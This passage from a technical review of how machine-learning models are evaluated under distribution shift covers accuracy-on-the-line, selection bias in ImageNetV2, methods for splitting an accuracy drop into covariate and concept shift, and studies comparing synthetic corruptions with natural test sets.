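When $q$ is 85, accuracy at both hospitals rises with $w$, so the models lie on a rising line even though the best of them rely most on the scanner. When $q$ is 50, the models that do best at the first hospital do worst at the second. A rising line therefore shows only that the scanner is still a better predictor than the lungs at the new hospital.

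Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this argument more generally in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited have the rising line, which makes them unsuitable for testing reliance on spurious correlations. They suggest building better datasets from natural interventions, such as a pandemic. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes related evidence from the NICO++ benchmark, whose creators measured the shifts in earlier datasets and found that they covered only a narrow range. A dataset with a rising line can still be enough for a hospital that only wants to know how accurate a model will be there.

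### Where the trend breaks down

The way a test set is built can make the relationship between accuracy on the original and new test sets nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only images, downloaded from several websites, that a ResNet-50 model got wrong. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, ImageNet-A accuracy rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy, so the plot has a sharp knee at that point.

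Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training labels and nuisance features together can reverse the trend, making standard and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. In one of their experiments, more training data always raised standard accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy when some labels were wrong.

A trend that holds for a new dataset as a whole can also fail for much of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several datasets. They searched the shifted test set for a subset of a given size with the lowest possible correlation between standard and shifted accuracy. The table gives the largest subset they found with a clearly negative correlation (−0.3 or below).

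| Dataset | Shifted test set | Largest subset with a negative trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (new hospital system) | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (demographic groups) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images (one of the new hospitals) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects, different photo collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife, new camera) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
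| PACS (objects, drawn as sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues checked whether their search had found negative correlations by chance. They measured the correlations on models not used in the search, and the correlations were still negative, though weaker, when those models had entirely different designs. Random subsets kept the positive trend. The correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the selected subsets aren't just collections of difficult images. The negative correlations could also have arisen if the models with the best standard scores output "no finding" more or less often than the others, which would help them on one diagnosis and hurt them on the other. But images with no finding made up 39% of the selected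 X-rays and 38% of the full set, so the search hadn't simply picked out one diagnosis.

It is less clear what the selected patients have in common. They differed from the rest in sex, race and some clinical attributes, but in a sample this large even small differences are statistically significant. Without a description of the subset, a hospital can't tell which of its patients are in it.

Some summaries of this work overstate its findings. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. A correlation of −0.60 means that better models tend to do worse on the subset, but the best model need not be the worst there, and the correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. One version of the paper says that the positive trend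 is "often" an artefact of pooling different examples, while the published abstract makes the safer claim that it can be.

### Why accuracy can fall without a failure of invariance

Models may be less accurate on new data because the examples are harder. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) uses a model to calculate a "confusion score" for each image, and finds that shifted datasets contain more high-scoring images, which accounts for much of the drop in accuracy.

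But a model's difficulty score can't distinguish difficulty from a failure of invariance. For the scanner model, the "hard" patients are the healthy ones on the ward scanner and the sick ones on the emergency scanner. The same paper attributes confusion partly to spurious correlations, such as a sea background that makes another object look like a ship. To show that examples are hard for reasons unrelated to the model's shortcuts, the tester needs a separate measure, such as how often people agree on the label.

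Difficulty and shift seem to have different effects. *OODBench* (2026) compared how much accuracy nine vision-language models lost on hard examples and on shifted ones. The losses on hard examples varied more from model to model, and models that lost more on one kind tended to lose less on the other ($r = -0.65$). With only nine models, that correlation could be due to chance ($p = 0.059$).

The mix of easy and hard questions can also change how models compare. Two models may be almost tied on a benchmark with mostly easy questions and far apart on one with mostly hard ones. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) examined 25 popular benchmarks and found that their mix often differs from an intended one.

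The score can also fall because the labels are faulty, as in a slicing test, or because they follow a different rule, such as Mount Sinai's liberal definition of pneumonia.

### Selection bias in ImageNetV2

A new test set can be harder than the original even when its creators try to match it. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 to this problem.

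The cause is that a selection frequency from a few annotators is a noisy estimate, so images from two sources can have the same observed frequency but different true frequencies on average. Suppose 90% of people would accept the label of a good image, and 50% would accept the label of a poor one. Suppose also that nine in ten ImageNet images are good, because ImageNet's creators had already filtered them, but only two in ten of the unfiltered Flickr candidates are. If eight out of ten annotators accept an ImageNet image's label, Bayes' rule gives a 98% probability that the image is good, and its true selection frequency is about 89% on average. A Flickr image with the same result has only a 52% probability of being good, and its true frequency averages 71%.

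In a simple mathematical model of this process, the matched set is a mixture of the distribution that the researchers wanted and the one they were trying to filter:

$$p_{\text{matched}} = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{Flickr}},$$

where $n$ is the number of annotators per image, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the spread of selection frequencies on Flickr. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten annotators, 29% of the matched set still follows the Flickr distribution. With 40 annotators, the share is 9%.

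Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new annotators look at each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original test images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas the original measurements had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead, at 73% against 71%. Engstrom and colleagues estimated how accurate models would be if ImageNetV2 had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet. Reweighting by the new measurements cut the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from 40 annotators are still somewhat noisy, and correcting for that noise reduced the fall to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. Selection therefore accounts for about 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The rest could come from other differences between the datasets, or from researchers gradually tuning their models to the original test set.

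Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, which suggests that the new images aren't harder for humans. This seems to conflict with the previous result, though the two may be compatible, because naming the object in a picture is a different task from confirming a proposed label.

### Fresh questions for language models

Language models are trained on web text, which may include published test questions and their answers. A lower score on new questions may therefore mean that the old score was too high. Suppose 30% of an old test was in the training data, and a model answers all of those questions correctly and 70% of the others. It scores $0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 70 = 79\%$. On new questions that are equally difficult but were not in the training data, it scores 70%.

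A tester can partly separate leakage from difficulty by including a model whose training ended before the old questions were published. If that model scores 60% on the old questions and 56% on the new ones, the new questions are probably harder, and about 4 points of any other model's drop may have the same cause. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by about the same amount.

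Possible leakage also makes good results hard to interpret. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models without further training, standard and shifted accuracy had a positive correlation of at least 0.62, even on the subsets where their other models had shown a negative one. They warn against calling this robustness, because the datasets are public and the models may have been trained on them. Alternatively, both the standard and the shifted images may have been new to the models, in which case the comparison doesn't test shift.

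Hidden test questions guard against this problem. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports results from a contest for language-model agents, which had 149 teams and separate sets of public and hidden tasks. The public and hidden rankings were clearly related on planning tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across 20 entries. On execution tasks, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 entries, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true correlation could be moderately positive. A low correlation could also arise either because teams tuned their agents to the public tasks or because the hidden tasks required different skills.

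Leakage would tend to change the models' ranking, because some models have been exposed to more of the old questions than others. The ranking hardly changed on ImageNetV2 and the new CIFAR-10 images, which is one reason Recht and colleagues doubt that overuse of the old test sets caused the fall in accuracy.

### Splitting a fall into its causes

With labels for the new data, a tester can estimate how much of a fall in accuracy comes from covariate shift and how much from concept shift. The earlier model gets 2% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones wrong, so its error rate is 6.5% when a quarter of the cases are hard. At a new hospital, three quarters of the cases are hard, and the model gets 24% of those wrong but still only 2% of the easy ones, so its error rate is $0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 24 = 18.5\%$.

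Let $P$ be the old distribution and $Q$ the new one, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss in each on inputs of kind $x$. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from the decomposition

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{concept shift}}.$$

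With the new mix but the old error rates, the model would get $0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 20 = 15.5\%$ of cases wrong. So 9 of the 12 points come from the change in the mix, and the other 3 come from the changed relation between input and label.

How much each change adds to the overall error depends on which change is counted first. If the error on hard cases rises to 24% while only a quarter of the cases are hard, that rise adds 1 percentage point. The change in the mix of easy and hard cases then adds 11.

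Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, remove this dependence with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. It averages each contribution over every possible order. If $C$ is the set of parts of the distribution that may have changed, and $v(S)$ is the change in loss when only the parts in $S$ take their new form, the share of part $d$ is

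$$\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{d\}} \binom{|C|-1}{|S|}^{-1} \Big( v(S \cup \{d\}) - v(S) \Big).$$

In the example, the mix gets 10 points, the average of 9 and 11, and the relation gets 2, the average of 3 and 1.

A more basic problem is that some kinds of input may occur in only one of the two places, so there is nothing to compare them with. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the two relations only on inputs that are reasonably common in both. Their method, DISDE, uses a shared distribution $S$ in which the frequency of $x$ is proportional to

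$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are its old and new frequencies. It then splits the change in loss into three steps:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The first step moves from the old inputs to the shared ones, the second changes the relation, and the third moves from the shared inputs to the new ones. In the example, hard cases make up half of the shared distribution, so the steps are 4.5, 2 and 5.5 points.

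| Method | Points from the mix | Points from the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 9 | 3 |
| Change the relation first | 11 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 10 | 2 |
| DISDE | 4.5 + 5.5 = 10 | 2 |

The size of each step helps a developer choose a repair. Cai and colleagues consider a model that predicts employment from census data, whose accuracy falls from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. If the first step is large, Maryland has more of the people for whom the model was already less accurate, and retraining on reweighted West Virginia data may help. If the second step is large, similar people have different chances of being employed in the two states, so the developer needs new labels or additional features. A large third step suggests that Maryland has kinds of people who were rare in West Virginia, and the remedy is to collect data about them. Cai and colleagues acknowledge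 that the boundary between the first and third steps is somewhat arbitrary in practice.

Unlike DISDE, the Shapley method needs a causal graph. It assumes that the graph is correct, the data include every variable in it, the graph's parts can change independently, and the new values lie within the range of the old data. The graph matters because different causes can produce identical losses. Suppose pneumonia becomes rarer and nothing else changes. If the graph has the disease causing the image, the method attributes the whole change to the rate of disease. A split by input instead finds two changes, because abnormal images are rarer and an ambiguous image is less likely to mean pneumonia.

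None of these splits isolates a failure of invariance. If the lungs always show whether a patient is ill, images relate to labels in the same way at every hospital. The scanner model's fall from 80% to 50% at the coin-toss hospital then comes entirely from the change in the mix of images, since scanner and diagnosis disagree more often there. Conversely, the concept-shift term can be large because the new labels are worse, even if the model ignores every nuisance factor.

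### Falls that affect only some groups

An average can also hide a large drop in accuracy for a small group. Singh and colleagues imagine a model for predicting hospital readmissions that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another. That 2-point loss could consist of a 20-point loss for one patient in ten. Their method, SHIFT, looks for such groups in two stages.

The first stage tests, separately for covariate shift and concept shift, whether any group above a minimum size has lost more than a set amount of performance. If it finds one, the second stage tests whether a change in only a few variables could explain the losses across all groups. Singh and colleagues flag the candidate explanations that the test fails to reject, without assuming that any of them is true.

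That choice makes the method less dependent on a causal graph, but it means that a long list of flagged variables may only reflect a small dataset, which has little power to reject anything. SHIFT also needs labels from both hospitals, and the user has to choose the minimum group size and the tolerable loss in advance.

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder focus on concept shift. They keep the old model fixed, fit the smallest correction that makes it work on the new data, and report which features the correction uses. This is how they found the change in the role of respiratory failure. The method assumes that the shift involves only a few features, and a correction made up of small changes to many features would be hard to identify.

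### Estimating the fall without new labels

Labels are often the most expensive part of a new dataset. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *MANDOLINE*, estimate a model's performance in a new place from labelled old data and unlabelled new data. The user first writes simple rules that sort examples into slices, such as whether a sentence contains "not". Mandoline compares how common the slices are in the two datasets and reweights the old examples to match:

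$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{\text{new}}(g(x_i))}{p_{\text{old}}(g(x_i))}\; \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $g(x_i)$ records which slices example $i$ belongs to.

Reweighting by slices avoids a common failure of reweighting by the full input. If every image from the new hospital carries a tag that no old image has, the two sets don't overlap, and no weights can make one resemble the other. The slices can leave out the tag if it doesn't affect the model's performance. In experiments with good slices, Mandoline's error was up to three times smaller than that of standard reweighting.

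Mandoline assumes that there is no concept shift and that the slices capture every relevant change in the inputs. In the example of easy and hard cases, it would estimate an error rate of 15.5% at the new hospital, but the true rate is 18.5%. The 3-point gap could not be detected without labels.

Another approach, from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), uses the linear trend. It measures how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. When accuracy follows a line, agreement does too, with almost the same slope and intercept. A tester can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. If the agreement figures don't form a line, the accuracies may not either.

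This method works least well under spurious correlations, which a tester would especially want to be warned about. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that a spurious correlation bends both the accuracy and agreement patterns into a "moon shape", with the agreement curve above the accuracy curve, so agreement would overestimate the models' accuracy. The method can still rank models well. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), its estimates had rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 with the true results on two shifted datasets, although the models' confidence was badly miscalibrated on both.

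Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, measure a model's stability without collecting new data. They find the smallest change in the distribution that would raise the model's loss to a given level $r$. The larger this change, the more stable the model.

Suppose the danger level is an error rate of 10%. The model that is wrong on 2% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones reaches that level when 44% of the cases are hard, up from 25% now. A second model is wrong on 6% of easy cases and 8% of hard ones. Its current error rate is also 6.5%, but no change in the mix of easy and hard cases can raise it above 8%.

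The full method allows two kinds of change. It can alter an example, from $\hat{z}$ to $z$, and it can make an example more or less common by changing its weight from 1 to $w$. The cost is

$$\theta_1\, w\, d(z, \hat{z}) + \theta_2\, \phi(w),$$

where $d$ measures how far the example has moved and $\phi$ measures how far its weight is from 1. The method searches for the cheapest combination of changes that brings the average loss to $r$. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, examples can't change and the method considers only shifts in the mix. If $\theta_2$ is infinite, it considers only altered examples, much like an adversarial attack.

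The user has to choose $r$, the distance $d$ and the two costs, and the ranking of the models may depend on these choices. The result also doesn't measure how likely a change is, since a change that is large by this measure can happen every winter while a smaller one never happens.

The comparison cannot distinguish between models with the same error rate if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and only the weights of the examples can change. The smallest reweighting that raises the error rate to a given level then puts more weight on the examples the model already gets wrong, and its size depends only on how many of those there are. The two models above, each with an error rate of 6.5%, would therefore be rated equally stable. To tell them apart, the tester has to restrict the reweighting to named groups such as easy and hard cases, let the examples themselves change,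 or use a loss that reflects the model's confidence.

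## Studies that apply several kinds of test to the same models

Altering old test images is much easier than collecting and labelling new ones, so a perturbation test would save a lot of work if it predicted the result of a new-data test. Researchers can check whether it does by running both tests on the same models. Comparisons that also include slicing are rarer.

### Corrupted photographs and new ones

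In 2020, Taori and colleagues ran the largest early comparison, testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. These included 38 corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated fog, several adversarial attacks, and natural datasets such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. A model has high effective robustness if its accuracy under such conditions is higher than its standard accuracy would predict. The study asked whether models with high effective robustness on altered images also had it on natural images. The table gives the correlations, excluding the ordinary models that define the baseline.

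| Natural test set | Corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (single video frames) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust (single video frames) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

There is almost no relation for the two sets of photographs, a moderate one for the video frames, and none for ImageNet-A, the set of images that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

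Taori and colleagues also checked corruptions individually, because an average over many could hide a single useful one. No corruption predicted results on every natural dataset. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most, but models trained on brightened or blurred images gained little effective robustness on new photographs.

The figure for ImageNetV2 is low partly because there was little to predict. Among accurate models, the best was only about 2 points above the baseline, and sampling error on 10,000 images is about half a point. Differences from the baseline were larger on ImageNet-R, the collection of drawings and sculptures. A model trained with two kinds of artificially altered images was 11.2 points above the baseline. One trained on adversarial images was 22.7 points above it and 5.7 points more accurate than the same model without that training. As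 Dünkel and colleagues point out, ImageNet-R changes the shape and perspective of objects as well as their style, so it is hard to say what carried over.

### Why a second study found much higher correlations

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, suspected that existing sets of corruptions included too many that damage images in the same way. They measured how much each pair of 40 corruptions overlaps by training one model on each and checking whether it became more robust to the other. Clustering these scores gave six groups, including blurs, colour distortions and changes of lighting.

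They then drew 1,000 random sets of 18 corruptions, three from each group. For 21 models, they correlated the average loss of accuracy on each set with the loss of accuracy on a natural dataset. The table shows the mean correlation for these balanced sets and the correlations for ImageNet-C (15 standard corruptions) and ImageNet-P (gradually changing images, scored by how often the prediction changes).

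| Natural test set | Balanced sets | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| ObjectNet | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) attributes the stronger correlation to the broader range of perturbations, but that can't be the main reason. Taori and colleagues had already averaged over 38 corruptions, and in the second study the ordinary ImageNet-C, without balancing, reaches a correlation of 0.86 on ImageNetV2. Balancing raised the mean correlation only from 0.70 to 0.75.

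The measure is a more likely explanation. Laugros and colleagues used the raw loss, standard accuracy minus shifted accuracy, which does not remove the effect of a model's general quality. Suppose ordinary models with 80% and 90% standard accuracy score 67% and 79% on new photographs, and 50% and 66% on corrupted ones. The better model loses less on both, 11 points instead of 13 on the new photographs and 24 instead of 30 on the corrupted ones. Across many such models, the two losses would be strongly correlated even though every model had zero effective robustness.

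Laugros and colleagues acknowledge that comparing raw losses requires models of similar standard accuracy, and say that theirs are similar enough. I doubt that the accuracies are very similar, because the models range from the small ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 trained on extra data.

With only 21 models, a correlation of 0.75 also has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89. The two studies used different models, so the difference in measures may not explain the whole gap. Finding out would require applying both measures to the same set of models.

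Someone who only wants the most accurate model for new photographs can use raw scores. Standard accuracy already predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly and requires no extra testing, so a corruption test is worth running for this purpose only if it adds information beyond standard accuracy. The first study found little sign that it does.

The same problem affects *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. It compared their raw scores under 15 artificial corruptions with their raw scores on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain and snow, and found an overall correlation of 0.76. The paper concludes that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions, which is too strong. Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.87),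 but artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.35), as did changes in brightness for night scenes (0.27). Artificial frost was a better guide to real fog (0.68) than artificial fog was. Resemblance between the artificial and real conditions can't explain that very well, but the general quality of the models might.

### Models that differ only in random seed

When a comparison uses only one trained copy of each model, luck can also look like a property of the design. To measure how much luck matters, D'Amour and colleagues in 2020 trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, differing only in the random seed, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest strength.

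| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (1.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. The copies that were most accurate under one corruption were not reliably the most accurate under another. None of the correlations between the corruptions, or between a corruption and standard accuracy, was clearly different from zero, though a true correlation of 0.2 could easily go undetected with 50 copies.

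The copies' accuracies on ObjectNet were close together but varied more than chance would explain. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers to 51% of ObjectNet images on average, compared with about 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease. The copies varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted risk and actual frequency of disease) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

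D'Amour and colleagues' slicing test gave weaker evidence. They tested ten copies of a skin-condition classifier on images grouped by skin type, and the copies' accuracies varied more on some skin types than on the full test set. Accuracy varies more by chance on small slices, so they shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation to expect. Only one of the four skin types they report stood out, with a p-value of 0.03. If skin type had no effect on the variation, four tests would still have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value that low. They call the analysis exploratory.

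For language, they trained five copies of BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one of the standard test sets. They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail, and on a suite of perturbation tests that add spelling errors or meaningless phrases. Accuracy on HANS correlated at between −0.1 and 0.2 with accuracy on each perturbation test. Correlations were higher between tests aimed at a similar weakness, reaching about 0.5 for two that add different meaningless phrases.

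Individual predictions can depend just as much on the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues tested a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records by shifting the recorded time of day and removing laboratory tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. One copy of the model was much more sensitive to these changes than another, and most of the decisions that flipped in the two copies involved different patients and different points in their records.

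They conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model and shouldn't be credited to the model's design without repeated training runs. Random variation between separately trained copies of a model pulls the correlations between results on corruptions and results on new photographs towards zero, although averaging over many corruptions removes some of that variation.

### Re-rendering an X-ray as if from another scanner

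Blur and contrast changes only crudely imitate a different scanner. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) try to generate the missing image that the other scanner would have made of the same patient. A model is invariant to the change of scanner if its prediction is the same for this image and the original.

They train a causal generative model on images labelled with the scanner and the patient's recorded sex. It consists of an encoder $E$, which compresses an image into a list of numbers, and a decoder $D$, which turns such a list back into an image. Both also receive the scanner $s$. To re-render an image $x$ for a different scanner $s'$, they compute

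$$u = E(x, s), \qquad \hat{x} = D(u, s').$$

The list $u$ is supposed to hold whatever is particular to the patient, such as the anatomy, so changing the scanner while keeping $u$ fixed should change only the scanner's contribution to the image.

They tested the method on PadChest, a collection of over 160,000 chest X-rays. They trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, nine on images from each of two scanners (three designs with three random seeds each), and tested them on real images from the other scanner. They selected these real images to match the original test set in age and rate of pneumonia. They then compared the change in performance on the real images with the change on re-rendered images and the change under five simple alterations, such as blur and sharpening. They repeated this for sex, for scanner and sex together, and for mammograms from three scanners not used in training.

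The table gives two correlations between predicted and real changes. Kendall's $\tau$ uses only the order of the results. It is the share of pairs predicted in the right order minus the share predicted in the wrong order.

| Shift | Re-rendered: correlation | Re-rendered: $\tau$ | Best simple alteration: correlation | Right direction (re-rendered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, X-rays | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 100% |
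| Sex, X-rays | 0.85 | 0.70 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex, X-rays | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | 0.53 | lower | 96% |

Performance fell on images from the Philips scanner and rose on images from the other scanner, IDC. The re-rendered images predicted both changes, while the simple alterations missed the rise. On Philips images, re-rendering predicted average precision (a score from 0 to 1) with an average error of 0.017, compared with 0.041 for the best simple alteration. On IDC images, blur did about as well as re-rendering. In mammography, re-rendering underestimated the drop in performance, especially for one of the three scanners.

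The 18 results in the first row form two groups of nine, one for each direction of the shift, and the distance between the groups can by itself produce a high ordinary correlation like the 0.93 here. Of the 153 possible pairs of results, 81 take one from each group. If the method ordered all of those correctly and the others no better than chance, $\tau$ would be $81/153$, or 0.53, slightly above the actual 0.49. So the method seems to predict which change of scanner does harm, but these results don't show that it can predict which of several classifiers the change will harm most. For scanner and sex together, the same calculation gives 0.77 and the actual figure is 0.83, so the method may have a little of that ability there. The real scanner test sets contained only 121 and 153 images with pneumonia, so the real ranking of the classifiers is also uncertain.

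Stammel and colleagues give no p-values because the pooled results share designs, training procedures and test images, so they aren't independent. The generator was also trained on images from the target scanners. These images didn't need diagnoses, but a hospital can't use the method for a scanner if no images from it are available.

The method also depends on a correct causal graph. The graph treats the scanner and the patient's sex as unrelated causes of the image and leaves out the diagnosis. Pneumonia was about three times as common in one scanner's test images as in the other's (6.1% versus 2.0%), so the generator could have learned some signs of disease as part of the scanner's style. Checks by radiologists would help rule this out, and Stammel and colleagues list them as future work.

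The comparison with simple alterations may also make the method look better than it is. Each alteration had one fixed strength for every model and scanner, whereas the generator was trained on images from the new scanner. A stronger baseline would adjust brightness, contrast and sharpness to match unlabelled images from that scanner.

### Perturbation scores and re-divided data

Some comparisons divide existing data into dissimilar parts instead of using new data. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested 12 large models trained on microscope images of tissue this way, with two ordinary ResNets for comparison. The models had to recognise cancer in four datasets.

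For their perturbation test, a program searched for the most harmful version of each of 11 alterations, such as noise, staining differences and rotation, at increasing strengths. The score is the average performance over all strengths,

$$\mathrm{PPI} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{AUC}(s)\, ds,$$

where $s$ is the strength and AUC is the probability that the model rates a random cancer image above a random healthy one. For the other test, they clustered the images by their features, trained on four clusters' worth of images and tested on the fifth. They then measured how far performance fell compared with an ordinary random split.

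In both tests, the large tissue models were more robust than the ResNets, and robustness did not improve further above about 600 million parameters. The results were less consistent on which tissue model is best. EXAONEPath, Virchow2, UNI2 and Phikon v2 consistently ranked highest under perturbation. The models named as stable on unfamiliar clusters were Virchow2, UNI2, H-Optimus-0 and H-Optimus-1, although the last two had shown no advantage under perturbation. Yajnik and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, so the extent of the agreement is unknown.

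Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. The perturbation score is higher for models that perform well at the start, while the cluster test measures only the fall in performance. For example, a model that stays at an AUC of 0.80 gets a perturbation score of 0.80, but one that falls steadily from 0.98 to 0.70 gets 0.84. The largest fall, 0.23 on average, was on a dataset whose ordinary split put tissue from the same patients in both training and test data, which probably inflated the ordinary score and therefore the fall.

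In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 models to compare 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets. Some training sets contained a spurious correlation, some had few examples of certain kinds, some lacked certain kinds entirely, and others combined these problems. A method that helped with one problem tended to help with the others. Combined problems were usually harder than single ones, but when one problem was much harder than the rest, adding the easier ones made little difference.

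This is evidence about training methods, because each problem required training a new model. In the datasets where Jeon and colleagues controlled the attributes, only the training data changed, and the test set also always contained every combination of attributes equally often. A method that is generally better at the task would therefore look better under every shift, much as good models lose less accuracy on both corrupted and new photographs.

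### Predicting which images will fail

Perturbation tests may still identify the inputs that a given model will get wrong, even if they are poor at ranking models. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 44 classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that researchers had displayed on a screen or printed, then photographed again under many camera settings.

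The researchers first applied nine artificial corruptions at two strengths to the original photographs. For each classifier, they took the images it got right before any alteration and ranked them by the average probability it gave to the correct class under corruption. A tester who can recapture only a fifth of the images would start with the lowest-ranked fifth. Under mild conditions, that fifth contained 67% of the failures on screen images and 45% of those on prints. Choosing a fifth by the model's original confidence found 58% and 36%, and choosing at random would find 20%.

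When Wei and colleagues reassigned the corruption scores among images of the same class, the ranking got worse, so the scores carry information about particular images and not only about hard classes. The recaptured photographs still show the same scenes, so they don't test whether the ranking would find failures caused by unfamiliar objects or backgrounds.

These results are consistent with the weak correlations for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. If a model barely recognises an image, it is likely to misclassify that image under many kinds of change, so a perturbation can identify such images. Effective robustness, which compares whole models after removing differences in their general accuracy, is much harder to predict.

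A tester can also perturb the new data. *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift* (2025) ranks models that outline structures in medical images. The ranking needs no labels because it is based on how consistent each model's predictions on the new images remain under small changes, such as added noise. The changes must be strong enough to make some models inconsistent, but not so strong that even good models become inconsistent. As with any measure of stability, the ranking is only sensible among models that already work reasonably well.

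### Language models

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's success on one shifted test set predicts its success on another. They fine-tuned seven language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested each model on seven other datasets, including HANS, the adversarial set ANLI, and PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words.

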